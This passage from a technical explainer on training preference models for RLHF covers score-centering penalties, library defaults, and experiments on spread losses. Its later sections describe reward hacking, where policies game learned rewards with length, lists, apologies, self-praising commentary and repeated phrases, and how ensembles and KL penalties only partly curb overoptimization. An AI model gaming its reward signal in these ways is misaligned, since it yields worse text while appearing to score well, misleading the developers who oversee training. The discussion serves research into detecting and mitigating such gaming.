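| A | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| B | −3.91 | −3.42 | 0.020 | 0.032 |

The ranking and the margin are unchanged, but both sigmoids are too high. The error also varies between prompts. If the policy nearly always writes A and humans write both texts equally often, c becomes −0.489. Offsets can therefore differ by almost 1 between prompts, even when centering works perfectly on each.

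This error does little harm to an ensemble, because all the models train on the same two sources and share the same c. It matters for the span-copying generator of Xue and colleagues, which uses the sigmoid of the score as if it were a probability. In the table, the ratio between the rewards for A and B, ignoring the language-model term, falls from about 34 to 24.

Centred scores average zero only when references and policy samples count equally, so the average over policy samples alone is not zero. Substituting c into that average gives −(KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p))/2, or −1.13 in the example. A fixed reward of −1 for texts without an end marker would then be higher than the average score of a finished sample.

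Converting scores to probabilities requires a separate calibration step. For each user, Xu and colleagues fit a non-decreasing curve that maps a score to the probability that the user preferred a text with that score in a comparison. They fit the curve to labelled pairs and refit it after each pass over the training data because the scores keep changing. This probability is different from the probability that a human wrote the text.

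### Pseudocode and settings

The penalty takes one extra line in the training loop:

```
for each batch of (prompt, preferred, rejected):
    s_pos = score(prompt, preferred)
    s_neg = score(prompt, rejected)
    bt_loss   = mean( -log_sigmoid(s_pos - s_neg) )
    centering = mean( (s_pos + s_neg)^2 )
    loss = bt_loss + eta * centering
    update the preference model to lower loss
```

The penalty squares the sum of each pair's scores before averaging over the batch, so positive and negative sums can't cancel. For example, two pairs with sums of +20 and −20 have an average squared sum of 400, but squaring their average sum would give zero. Scores can cancel in the same way in a training log's mean score, so a mean near zero doesn't show that each prompt is centred.

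EasyDeL, a training library built on JAX, adds the penalty to a loss that training minimises, which confirms the intended sign. The algorithm in *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a guide to preference models for images and text, does the same. *BaseReward* calls the technique "zero-coefficient regularization".

The default differs between libraries. Hugging Face's TRL training library leaves the penalty off unless the user sets a coefficient, and its documentation, *Reward Modeling*, recommends 0.01. EasyDeL applies the penalty by default with a coefficient of 0.1, although the usage example in Zare Chavoshi's *Source code for easydel.trainers.reward_trainer.reward_config* (2025) sets 0.01. A user who moves a training script between the two libraries without setting the coefficient will therefore train with a different loss.

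The effect of a coefficient also depends on the form of the penalty. Xu and colleagues square the mean of the two scores instead of their sum. Since ((s⁺ + s⁻)/2)² is a quarter of (s⁺ + s⁻)², their coefficient of 0.01 has the same effect as 0.0025 on the squared sum. The last column below shows how much these differences can matter for the chain in which A always beats B and B always beats C.

| Source | Quantity squared | Coefficient | Equivalent for the squared sum | Margin in the chain |
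|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Mean | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 3.9 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | Sum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| TRL, recommended value | Sum | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.8 |
| EasyDeL, default | Sum | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their final model.

Sources also differ on why to use the penalty. EasyDeL's *Reward Model Training* presents it as a way to avoid overly positive or negative scores on all inputs, which matches its effect on the offset. *Reward Modelling*, a guide to a tool that supports TRL's methods, recommends it "for improved training stability". The Bradley-Terry gradient does not depend on the offset, so a drifting offset does not by itself disturb preference learning, but it can cause rounding errors that do. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart, so scores of 100.2 and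 100.1 both become 100 and their margin disappears. Representable numbers are much closer together near zero, and centering keeps the scores there as long as the margins stay moderate.

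## Does centering help in practice, and what are the alternatives?

In the clearest test of score centering, Xu and colleagues trained preference models with and without the centering penalty and changed nothing else. The penalty barely changed how often the models correctly ranked two responses to the same prompt, but it made a difference of several percentage points when a later training step compared scores across prompts. Other evidence is weaker, and some of it includes no comparison model trained without the penalty.

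### A test with and without the penalty

The preference models in this test take the user as an input, so the same text can get different scores for different users. Each user in the main training set provides only 25 to 150 labelled pairs, but unlabelled responses are plentiful, with about 150,000 in the pool for Reddit summaries.

The method, PerSPL, turns this pool into training data by guessing labels. It first trains a model on the labelled pairs and fits a curve for each user that converts scores to probabilities. It then labels a response as good for that user if its probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.8, and bad if it is below another, such as 0.2, and discards the responses in between. Finally, it trains a newly initialised model on both the labelled pairs and the guessed labels, and repeats the cycle.

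A guessed label depends on a single score, so there is no subtraction to cancel the offset. In the earlier example, with scores of 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for the other, the guesses would mostly reflect which prompt a response belongs to. Within-prompt accuracy would not reveal this, so Xu and colleagues add cross-prompt accuracy, which compares the preferred text of one random pair with the rejected text of another. Of the four possible comparisons in the example, only 1 against 100 scores the rejected text higher, so cross-prompt accuracy is 75% while within-prompt accuracy is 100%. Centering both pairs at zero raises cross-prompt accuracy to 100%.

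The bound on cross-prompt loss from the previous section has a short proof. Take two independent pairs from one user, with margins m₁ and m₂ and midpoints μ₁ and μ₂. The preferred score of the first pair minus the rejected score of the second equals a + z, where

a = (m₁ + m₂)/2 and z = μ₁ − μ₂.

Write ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^−t) for the loss. Its second derivative, σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), never exceeds 1/4, so

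ℓ(a + z) ≤ ℓ(a) + ℓ′(a) · z + z²/8.

Swapping the two pairs changes the sign of z but leaves a alone, so the middle term averages to zero. Because ℓ is convex, ℓ(a) is at most the mean of ℓ(m₁) and ℓ(m₂), which averages out to the Bradley-Terry loss. The average of z² is twice the variance of the midpoints. Adding these up gives

cross-prompt loss ≤ Bradley-Terry loss + (variance of the midpoints)/4.

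The bound is fairly tight when offsets are small. If two responses to one prompt score 2.5 and 1.5 and two responses to another score 0.5 and −0.5, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313 and the midpoint variance is 1. The bound is then 0.563, and the actual cross-prompt loss is 0.497. The bound is much looser when offsets are large. For the pairs (101, 100) and (1, 0), it is about 625, but the actual loss is about 25 because the loss grows only linearly once a comparison is badly wrong. Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for judging single responses against a threshold, where the extra loss is at most half the average squared distance between a pair's midpoint and the threshold.

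The experiments switch the penalty and the unlabelled data on and off separately to test whether either makes a difference. HelpSteer2 contains responses that people rated on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and the experiment simulates users who weight these attributes differently. The Reddit data contain real people's choices between summaries. The table gives within-prompt accuracy, in per cent, for the users in the main training set.

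| Training | HelpSteer2, milder user differences | HelpSteer2, sharper user differences | Reddit, 100 pairs per user | Reddit, 150 pairs per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 70.9 | 65.4 | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| With centering | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| With unlabelled responses | 66.5 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 |
| With both | 71.6 | 66.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Centering alone changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Without centering, the unlabelled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points, and with centering they raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points. So the penalty mostly kept the unlabelled responses from lowering accuracy. A developer who doesn't need cross-prompt comparisons would have gained nothing from it here.

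The gain from unlabelled data was smaller for new users, to whom the model adapts afterwards using 10 to 50 pairs. It ranged from 0.0 to 0.6 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in only one of the four settings.

The natural explanation is that centering improves the guessed labels, but the evidence for this is mixed. On HelpSteer2, centering raised the precision of the most confident tenth of guesses by about 2.2 points. On Reddit, where the unlabelled data had done the most harm, precision fell by an estimated 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 3.7 points, so it is unclear whether centering helped or hurt there.

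Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty while training only on labelled pairs. At their usual coefficient of 0.01, the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss on held-out data fell slightly, by 0.006 on HelpSteer2 and 0.002 on Reddit, and within-prompt accuracy did not measurably change. Cross-prompt loss fell at every strength they tried, in all 70 comparisons with an uncentred model. At a coefficient of 0.1, it fell by 0.159 on HelpSteer2 and 0.093 on Reddit. A coefficient of 1 was too strong for the original task and raised the pairwise loss by 0.066 and 0.078.

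Hugging Face recommends a value of 0.04 on this scale, which uses the squared mean of the two scores. That is well below the harmful value, but EasyDeL's default of 0.4 is uncomfortably close to it.

Xu and colleagues trained only a small linear layer on the hidden states of a frozen 8-billion-parameter preference model. Centering might have a larger effect, good or bad, in a network that can adjust all its parameters. Their layer also has no constant b, so the penalty could act only through the weights on the features. The ablation compares centering only with no centering, and subtracting each prompt's average score before guessing the labels might have prevented the same damage.

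The benefit of the unlabelled data also depends on which models generated the responses. In another test, with 20% of the preference labels deliberately reversed, the full method beat centred training on labelled pairs by 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same six language models as the labelled ones. The gain fell to 0.7 points when they all came from two other models.

All of these experiments measure how well a preference model predicts choices. No policy was trained on the scores, so the experiments do not directly test whether centering leads to better text.

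### Evidence from other systems

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) put a centred score into a policy's reward. The aim was to produce plausible but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, for use in training other models. The preference model, with 4 billion parameters, learned from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared sum of the two scores. It ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly.

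Di and colleagues credit the penalty with improving the separation between good and bad solutions. Their histogram shows the two groups of scores far apart, but they plot it only for the centered model. On a task this easy, the Bradley-Terry term would separate the groups without the penalty. Centering could still sharpen such a histogram, because the histogram pools scores from many prompts and differences in their offsets blur it. Xu and colleagues drew the same kind of plot with and without the penalty, and the two groups overlapped much less with it.

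Di and colleagues use the score in a way that does need a stable offset. They clip it to between −3.5 and 3.5, round it to one of eleven values and rescale it to between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a plausible wrong solution scores 3.34 and an obviously wrong one −3.13. If the model had added 7 to both, both would have hit the upper limit, and this part of the reward would no longer have favoured the plausible one. Training on the finished wrong solutions improved already trained models by 2.03% on average. But the baselines in that comparison differ in where the wrong solutions come from, and none of them changes the preference model's loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of centering.

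The evidence for the option in Hugging Face's TRL library is harder to assess. The documentation cites a proposed code change, pull request 1932, for "reference results", but includes no figures and does not specify whether the tests included a model without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues, however, left the penalty out of their final model.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a variant of centering on generated text in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They observe that the hidden-state vectors of preference models vary a lot in geometric length. The score is w · h + b, so a longer vector h gives a more extreme score even if it points in the same direction. They regard this variation in length as the main reason that preference models generalise badly to new texts. Their remedy pushes the sum of all scores in a training batch towards zero,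 whereas the usual penalty treats each pair separately.

The difference matters for what gets fixed. Let S be the sum of the scores in one pair, and suppose the penalty squares the total over a batch of B random pairs. Its average is then

B · (variance of S) + B² · (mean of S)².

Squaring each pair's sum separately and adding the squares gives B · (variance of S) + B · (mean of S)². Compared with the ordinary penalty, the batch version therefore puts B times as much weight on the global mean relative to differences between prompts. With a batch of 64 pairs, it mostly penalizes the global mean.

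Hong and colleagues found that policies trained with their variant as the reward agreed better with a separate "gold" preference model, which stood in for people's true preferences, than policies trained with plain Bradley-Terry models. They report that, with 8-billion-parameter preference models, the variant raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of instruction following, by 7% and shortened answers by 40%.

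That last experiment used RLOO, whose baseline cancels any offset in a prompt's scores. So if the penalty caused the improvement, it must have done so by changing the differences between scores, perhaps by restraining the extreme ones, rather than by fixing their level. This is the best sign so far that a centering-like penalty can improve text, but only as a regulariser of the network. It doesn't support the usual argument for centering, that it makes scores comparable across prompts.

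### Other ways to fix the level

Several methods deal with the offset after training, when the score becomes a reward. They differ in which part of the score they fix.

| Method | Overall level | Level differences between prompts | Size of score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract one mean after training | Fixed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Centering penalty | Fixed | Reduced | No direct limit for an isolated pair |
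| Subtract a reference text's score | Fixed | Replaced by differences between the references | Unchanged |
| Apply a sigmoid to that difference | Fixed | Replaced by differences between the references | Reward has an upper and a lower limit |
| GRPO standardisation | Removed | Removed | Rescaled to the same standard deviation for every prompt |
| Constraints on the margin | Unchanged | Unchanged | Limited |

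Subtracting a single mean, as the InstructGPT team did, is the oldest of these methods and requires the least computation. Stiennon and colleagues had already shifted their scores in 2020 so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. In the example with scores of 101, 100, 1 and 0, subtracting the mean of 50.5 gives 50.5, 49.5, −49.5 and −50.5, so a threshold of zero still accepts both texts for one prompt and neither for the other. The shift is enough when the policy's training uses a fixed reward for failed texts and the offsets hardly vary between prompts.

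Subtracting the score of a reference text for the same prompt removes the whole offset, and it works with a preference model that someone else has trained. It requires scoring one extra text per prompt. Developers can store that score if the preference model is frozen, but they have to recompute it whenever the model is updated. The new zero depends on the reference, so equally good answers to two prompts will get different rewards if one prompt has an excellent reference and the other a poor one. The centering penalty has a similar weakness, because its zero is the midpoint of whatever pair the training data contained.

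Wang and colleagues, as described earlier, passed the difference through a sigmoid and took the logarithm. A related reward from 2025, known as preference as reward, leaves out the logarithm:

reward = σ(s(x, y) − s(x, y_ref)).

Both versions of the reward level off for texts that score far above the reference, where a high score may well reflect an error in the preference model, but they differ greatly for bad texts. The table shows how much each reward rises when a text's score rises by one point.

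| Score relative to the reference | Gain in log σ | Gain in σ |
|---|---|---|
| from −4 to −3 | 0.970 | 0.029 |
| from 0 to 1 | 0.380 | 0.231 |
| from 4 to 5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

With the logarithm, the policy gains the most reward by improving its worst texts. If the logarithm is left out, the reward stays between 0 and 1, and the policy gains most by improving texts that score close to the reference. The argument for limiting high rewards in these ways is that very high rewards track real quality poorly and make the value function in PPO harder to train.

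The choice of reference matters much more when the reward is the sigmoid itself rather than its logarithm. A sample from the starting policy is convenient, since the trained policy begins at the same level and the sigmoid is steepest there. A human reference can be a bad choice if the preference model was trained on pairs labelled by origin. If two policy samples score 5 and 7 points below the human text, their sigmoids are 0.0067 and 0.0009, so a two-point gap in score shrinks to less than 0.006 in reward. With the logarithm, the gap stays close to 2.

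GRPO's normalization also weakens the restraint that an upper limit on the reward places on the policy. Three samples that score 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference have sigmoids of 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998. These differences are tiny, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.36, 0.36 and 1.00. The raw scores would have given −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the policy is still under almost full pressure to move towards the highest score.

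GRPO already removes the offset, so centering does not help it in that respect. Centering also discards any information in the score levels about which prompts have good answers, so it cannot help with a threshold or with PerSPL's guessed labels.

Some developers worry more about the growth of the scores than about their level. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that scores scale out of control during reinforcement learning because preference-model training lacks constraints. Their method constrains the margin between the scores in each pair, using the ratio of the two texts' lengths and the similarity of their contents. This addresses margins that keep widening, as they can when a human text always wins, but it does not constrain the offset.

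### When all samples score alike

GRPO needs the preference model to distinguish between samples from the same policy. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on pairs labelled by origin can work against this. In the paper's setting, a small policy learns to write like a stronger "teacher" model, whose answers replace human references. An updated preference model learns to score the teacher's answer above eight samples from the policy, and its scores for those samples become the rewards.

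Let r be the score of the teacher's answer and s₁ to s_K the scores of K samples for the same prompt, with mean s̄. The Bradley-Terry loss is the average of

log(1 + e^(sᵢ − r)).

As a function of sᵢ, this expression is strictly convex: its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so

loss ≥ log(1 + e^(s̄ − r)).

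The two sides are equal only if all the samples have the same score, so for a fixed teacher score and mean, the loss is lowest when the spread is zero.

If the teacher's answer scores 2 and three samples score −1, −2 and −3, the average loss is 0.0245. If all three samples score −2, the loss is 0.0181. Scoring the samples equally lowers the loss by 0.0063 but removes every distinction between them. This reduction shrinks as the margins between the teacher's answer and the samples grow, because the loss curve becomes flatter.

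A centering penalty, which includes the variance of the sample scores, would further discourage spread in the scores. With a coefficient of 0.01, the variance of 2/3 here would add 0.0067 to the loss, about as much as the Bradley-Terry term adds for the same spread. Cui and colleagues did not use a centering penalty, so their results show the effect of the preference loss alone.

The proof does not mean that scores must collapse. Cui and colleagues point out that the teacher's score and the mean also change during training. The ideal score derived earlier also varies between samples when the teacher and the policy produce some of the same texts. The pressure towards equal scores should therefore be strongest where their outputs hardly overlap.

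To see how often the scores within a group have a low spread, Cui and colleagues recorded the scores of all 192,000 groups of eight samples in a training run with a 3-billion-parameter policy and GPT-5 as the teacher. They called a group's spread low if its standard deviation was below 15% of the standard deviation over all scores at that step. About 8.5% of the groups had a low spread. This share was nearly the same in the early, middle and late parts of training, so the problem persisted but did not get steadily worse, although the proof gave reason to fear that it might.

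GRPO then magnifies whatever differences remain. Suppose one sample should score 0.1 and another 0, but the preference model scores the better one 0.1 too low and the worse one 0.1 too high. The better sample then gets 0 and the worse gets 0.1. In a group of two, GRPO turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy learns the wrong preference as strongly as if the gap were large. If the true scores had been 1 and 0, the same errors would have produced 0.9 and 0.1, which are still in the right order. In general, errors of up to e in each score cannot reverse the order if every gap exceeds 2e. Cui and colleagues also prove that the effect of a small error on the standardised scores is at most inversely proportional to the group's standard deviation.

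Their remedy has two parts. While the preference model trains, an extra loss pulls the scores of each group towards a bell-shaped pattern. It sorts the K scores from lowest to highest and compares the one in position j with the target

tⱼ = s̄ + Φ⁻¹((j − 0.5)/K),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the corresponding point of a standard normal distribution. For eight samples, the targets lie about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below the group's mean. The extra loss is the average squared distance from the targets, with a weight of 0.01.

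For three samples with a mean of −2, the targets are −2.97, −2 and −1.03, so scores of −3, −2 and −1 fit almost perfectly. Three equal scores would add a penalty of 0.62, or 0.0062 after weighting, which nearly cancels the 0.0063 reduction in Bradley-Terry loss from making them equal. With larger margins, that reduction shrinks while the penalty stays the same, so keeping the spread gives a lower total loss.

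The other part changes the rewards during policy training. It standardises the scores in a group and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5, keeping the signs. GRPO then standardises the results again. Four samples with advantages of 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37 end up with 1.40, 0.18, −0.18 and −1.40. The order stays the same, but the gap between the best two samples grows from 1.03 to 1.23.

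With both parts in place, the share of low-spread groups stayed below 2%. The remaining groups each consisted of eight identical texts, which any preference model would score equally. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise to the advantages, the best sample in a group remained the best 91% of the time, compared with 80% for ordinary training. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter policy, doubling the group size was no substitute, since it lowered the share of low-spread groups only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

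The texts also improved. A 72-billion-parameter language model judged answers on a set of chatbot conversations. It preferred the 3-billion-parameter policy's answers to the reference answers in 45.3% of comparisons, up from 25.1% with ordinary training. Human judges showed the same trend. The next table separates the two parts, using the judge model's average score for the same policy after one and two passes of training against the preference model.

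| Version | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Spread loss only | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Power transform only | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

Restoring the spread made the policy worse at first and better later. Cui and colleagues suggest that the extra loss initially organises the scores without separating the best samples more clearly. A simpler problem may also contribute. The spread loss sets how far apart the scores lie, but their order still comes from the preference model, so if that order is mostly noise, the loss spreads out the noise. The gains after two passes suggest that the order usually contained some real information in these experiments. The exact shape of the targets mattered less. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, constraining only the variance instead of the full bell shape lowered the score from 47.36 to 46.83.

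The remedy does not replace centering. Its targets move with the group's mean, so adding a constant to every score changes neither the spread loss nor the Bradley-Terry loss, and neither loss fixes the offset. Adding the usual centering penalty would create a conflict, because it pulls the samples' scores together while the spread loss pushes them apart. As shown earlier, that penalty expands into (r + s̄)² plus the variance of the samples' scores. A developer who needs both a fixed offset and a healthy spread could therefore penalise (r + s̄)² alone, which still pulls the level of each prompt's scores towards zero but puts no direct pressure on the differences between samples. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues tested that version.

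## How can a generator game the learned reward?

A preference model can give its highest score to a bad text even when its scores have a stable offset and an adequate spread. Training then makes the generator produce more texts of that kind. Sometimes the score depends on surface cues, such as length or stock phrases, or is wrong about texts unlike any in the training pairs. In other cases the score is accurate, but the generator exaggerates the habits that distinguish human writing until the text gets worse.

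### Surface cues

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, asked two Chinese-language policies for a text message to a friend after a break-up. The message had to use food as a metaphor and never mention the break-up. The policy trained on a Bradley-Terry score wrote about slow-cooked soup, but it also added a heading describing the message as emotionally intelligent and an analysis praising its balance of empathy and boundaries, neither of which belongs in a text to a friend. The other policy, trained with a different judge, wrote only the message. According to Jia and colleagues, preference models may favour this kind of self-justification.

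A generator can game a learned reward by adding a single phrase that the reward model scores too highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

When preference pairs are labelled by origin, with human text preferred over policy samples, the reward model can learn to reward any feature that separates the two. Suppose people write film reviews without headings and often start mid-thought. A policy could then score well by opening with "ok so I finally watched this last night and honestly, wow", even if the rest of the review contained nothing about the film.

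Judged pairs also contain cues such as length. Across public preference datasets, the longer text is preferred 56% to 63% of the time (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Optimisation amplifies this preference. If the longer text wins 60% of pairs and the model has no other cue, the best-fitting reward margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With a KL weight of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer text by e^(0.405/0.05), or about 3,300.

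The same researchers measured how much a preference model relied on style. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a public dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which contains each answer in a short version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The model picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer was more elaborate. They then gave more weight to training pairs that discouraged reliance on style. Accuracy rose to 56.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate but fell to 73.6% when the correct one was, so some of the original success had come from style.

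The scores themselves also correlated with length in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), where the standard Bradley-Terry model had a correlation of 0.488 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons.

### Texts unlike any training pair

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) shows how a heavily over-trained policy responded when asked to name a company that gives back to the community. The answer never names one and soon starts repeating that companies should "ensure compliance and ensure transparency and integrity in order to ensure compliance". The preference model used in training scored this text 7.1, while the "gold" model that stood in for people scored it −0.9.

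Such errors can arise even if the model fits its training pairs perfectly. Suppose the score adds 1 for each relevant fact and a learned weight for each repeated phrase. If no text in the training pairs repeats itself, the loss doesn't depend on that weight, so it stays near its random starting value. Below, the weight is +0.3 in one model and −0.2 in another.

| Text | Relevant facts | Repeated phrases | Score, model 1 | Score, model 2 |
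|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 4 | −1 |

Both models rank A above B, and testing them on ordinary text would reveal no difference between them. But a policy trained to maximize the first model's score learns to write texts like C, which the second model ranks last.

According to Lambert, when optimisation goes wrong, policies tend to produce repeated text, switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches badly wrong answers.

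### Going past the human distribution

A perfect score can also lead to bad text, because with a small KL weight the optimal policy overshoots the human distribution. Suppose 40% of sentences in human stories mention a sound, smell or texture, compared with 20% in the starting policy's stories, and sentences are independent of one another. With a KL weight of 0.5, the optimal share is 64%. With a weight of 0.1 it is 99.98%, and a story might begin like this:

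"The kettle clicked off. Rain ticked on the tin roof. The hall smelled of wet wool and oranges. The banister was cold and slightly sticky."

Any of these sentences could come from a good story, but a story made up entirely of them never develops a plot. Collecting more pairs wouldn't help, because the score already correctly measures how much more often people write such sentences.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

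Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether preference models with the same accuracy lead to the same policies. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 preference models per task and size. The table gives mean held-out accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 25 models.

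| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Best-of-n selection revealed differences between models within each group that are almost interchangeable by this measure. With the 3-billion-parameter models, an average Reddit summary scored 0.67. The best of 64 scored 2.88 under the model used to select it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models pretrained with a different seed. About a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model used for selection. Two models with different pretraining gave the same summary out of 64 the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models that shared their pretraining.

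As the policy trained on one preference model's score with reinforcement learning, the preference models' rankings of its outputs diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

If the models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five models and used a larger preference model to compare the selected texts with ordinary samples from the starting policy. The table gives the win rates, in per cent, for 3-billion-parameter models, with the mean used as the ensemble's score.

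| Source of the score | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0 | 81.6 |

The larger preference model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors, so the team also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, to compare the texts. Its comparisons again favoured the ensembles over single models. The advantage of varied pretraining was statistically significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

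Reinforcement learning takes the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, and at that distance the gains could reverse. The next table shows the larger model's average score for Reddit summaries after training with different KL weights. The ensembles use the mean score of five differently pretrained models.

| KL weight | Single model, 220 million | Ensemble, 220 million | Single model, 3 billion | Ensemble, 3 billion |
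|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.73 | 2.37 |

With the smallest models, loosening the penalty helps at first and then does serious damage, which the ensemble reduces but doesn't prevent. The 3-billion-parameter models look safe over this range, but evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than evaluation with the larger preference model, with win rates falling as the policy moved away from its starting point.

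Some hacks appeared whichever model or ensemble supplied the reward. In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50% when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post, although people had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contain errors.

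The arithmetic of averaging explains why ensembles cannot remove these hacks. If each of K models has an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the mean has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

If each of five reward models has error variance v, their average has error variance 0.2v when the errors are independent but 0.84v when their pairwise correlation is 0.8. Models in an ensemble learn from the same comparisons, so they tend to pick up the same cues. Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near their training data but underestimate it far away, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats failures shared by every member as the limit of what averaging can do.

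Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining the models' scores cautiously, such as by taking the lowest, practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n and improved performance by up to 70%. With PPO, this approach also needed a small KL penalty. However, the preference labels came from a gold model, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human noise. Human preferences for length or lists can give every model in an ensemble the same bias, which random label noise does not do.

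### How quality falls as optimisation continues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the best-known measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large preference model as the gold standard, trained smaller models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

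For reinforcement learning, let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where the constants a and b depend on the size of the preference model and its dataset. Setting the derivative a − b · log d − b to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, where the gain equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is about 20. By a divergence of 148, the whole gain has disappeared.

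Gao and colleagues found that the constants vary smoothly with the number of parameters in the preference model, so a developer can predict the gold score. Larger policies gained less from the training but over-optimised by about the same amount, and their gold scores peaked at a similar KL divergence. In this setup, a KL penalty could keep a policy from diverging too far. It also raised the learned score at a given KL divergence, but didn't measurably improve the gold score there.

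The problem also occurs without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, like that of Rafailov and colleagues, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The same formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

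Gao and colleagues couldn't describe the effect of dataset size as cleanly as that of model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law for it from a simplified model. Each possible text has a quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

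σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all texts that could answer a given prompt. The comparisons involve at most 2M texts, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of any others. Even if it always found the best of those 2pM texts, the best of N normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The KL limit restricts how strongly the policy can favour the texts it knows to be good.

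If p is 1, then 10,000 comparisons support a gain of up to 4.5σ, and a million support up to 5.4σ. A hundred times more data raises the maximum gain by about a fifth, and the useful KL divergence only from about 10 to 14.5. Aouad and colleagues trained preference models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score. This match is notable because real preference models generalise to texts outside their comparisons, which the derivation rules out.

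### Creative writing

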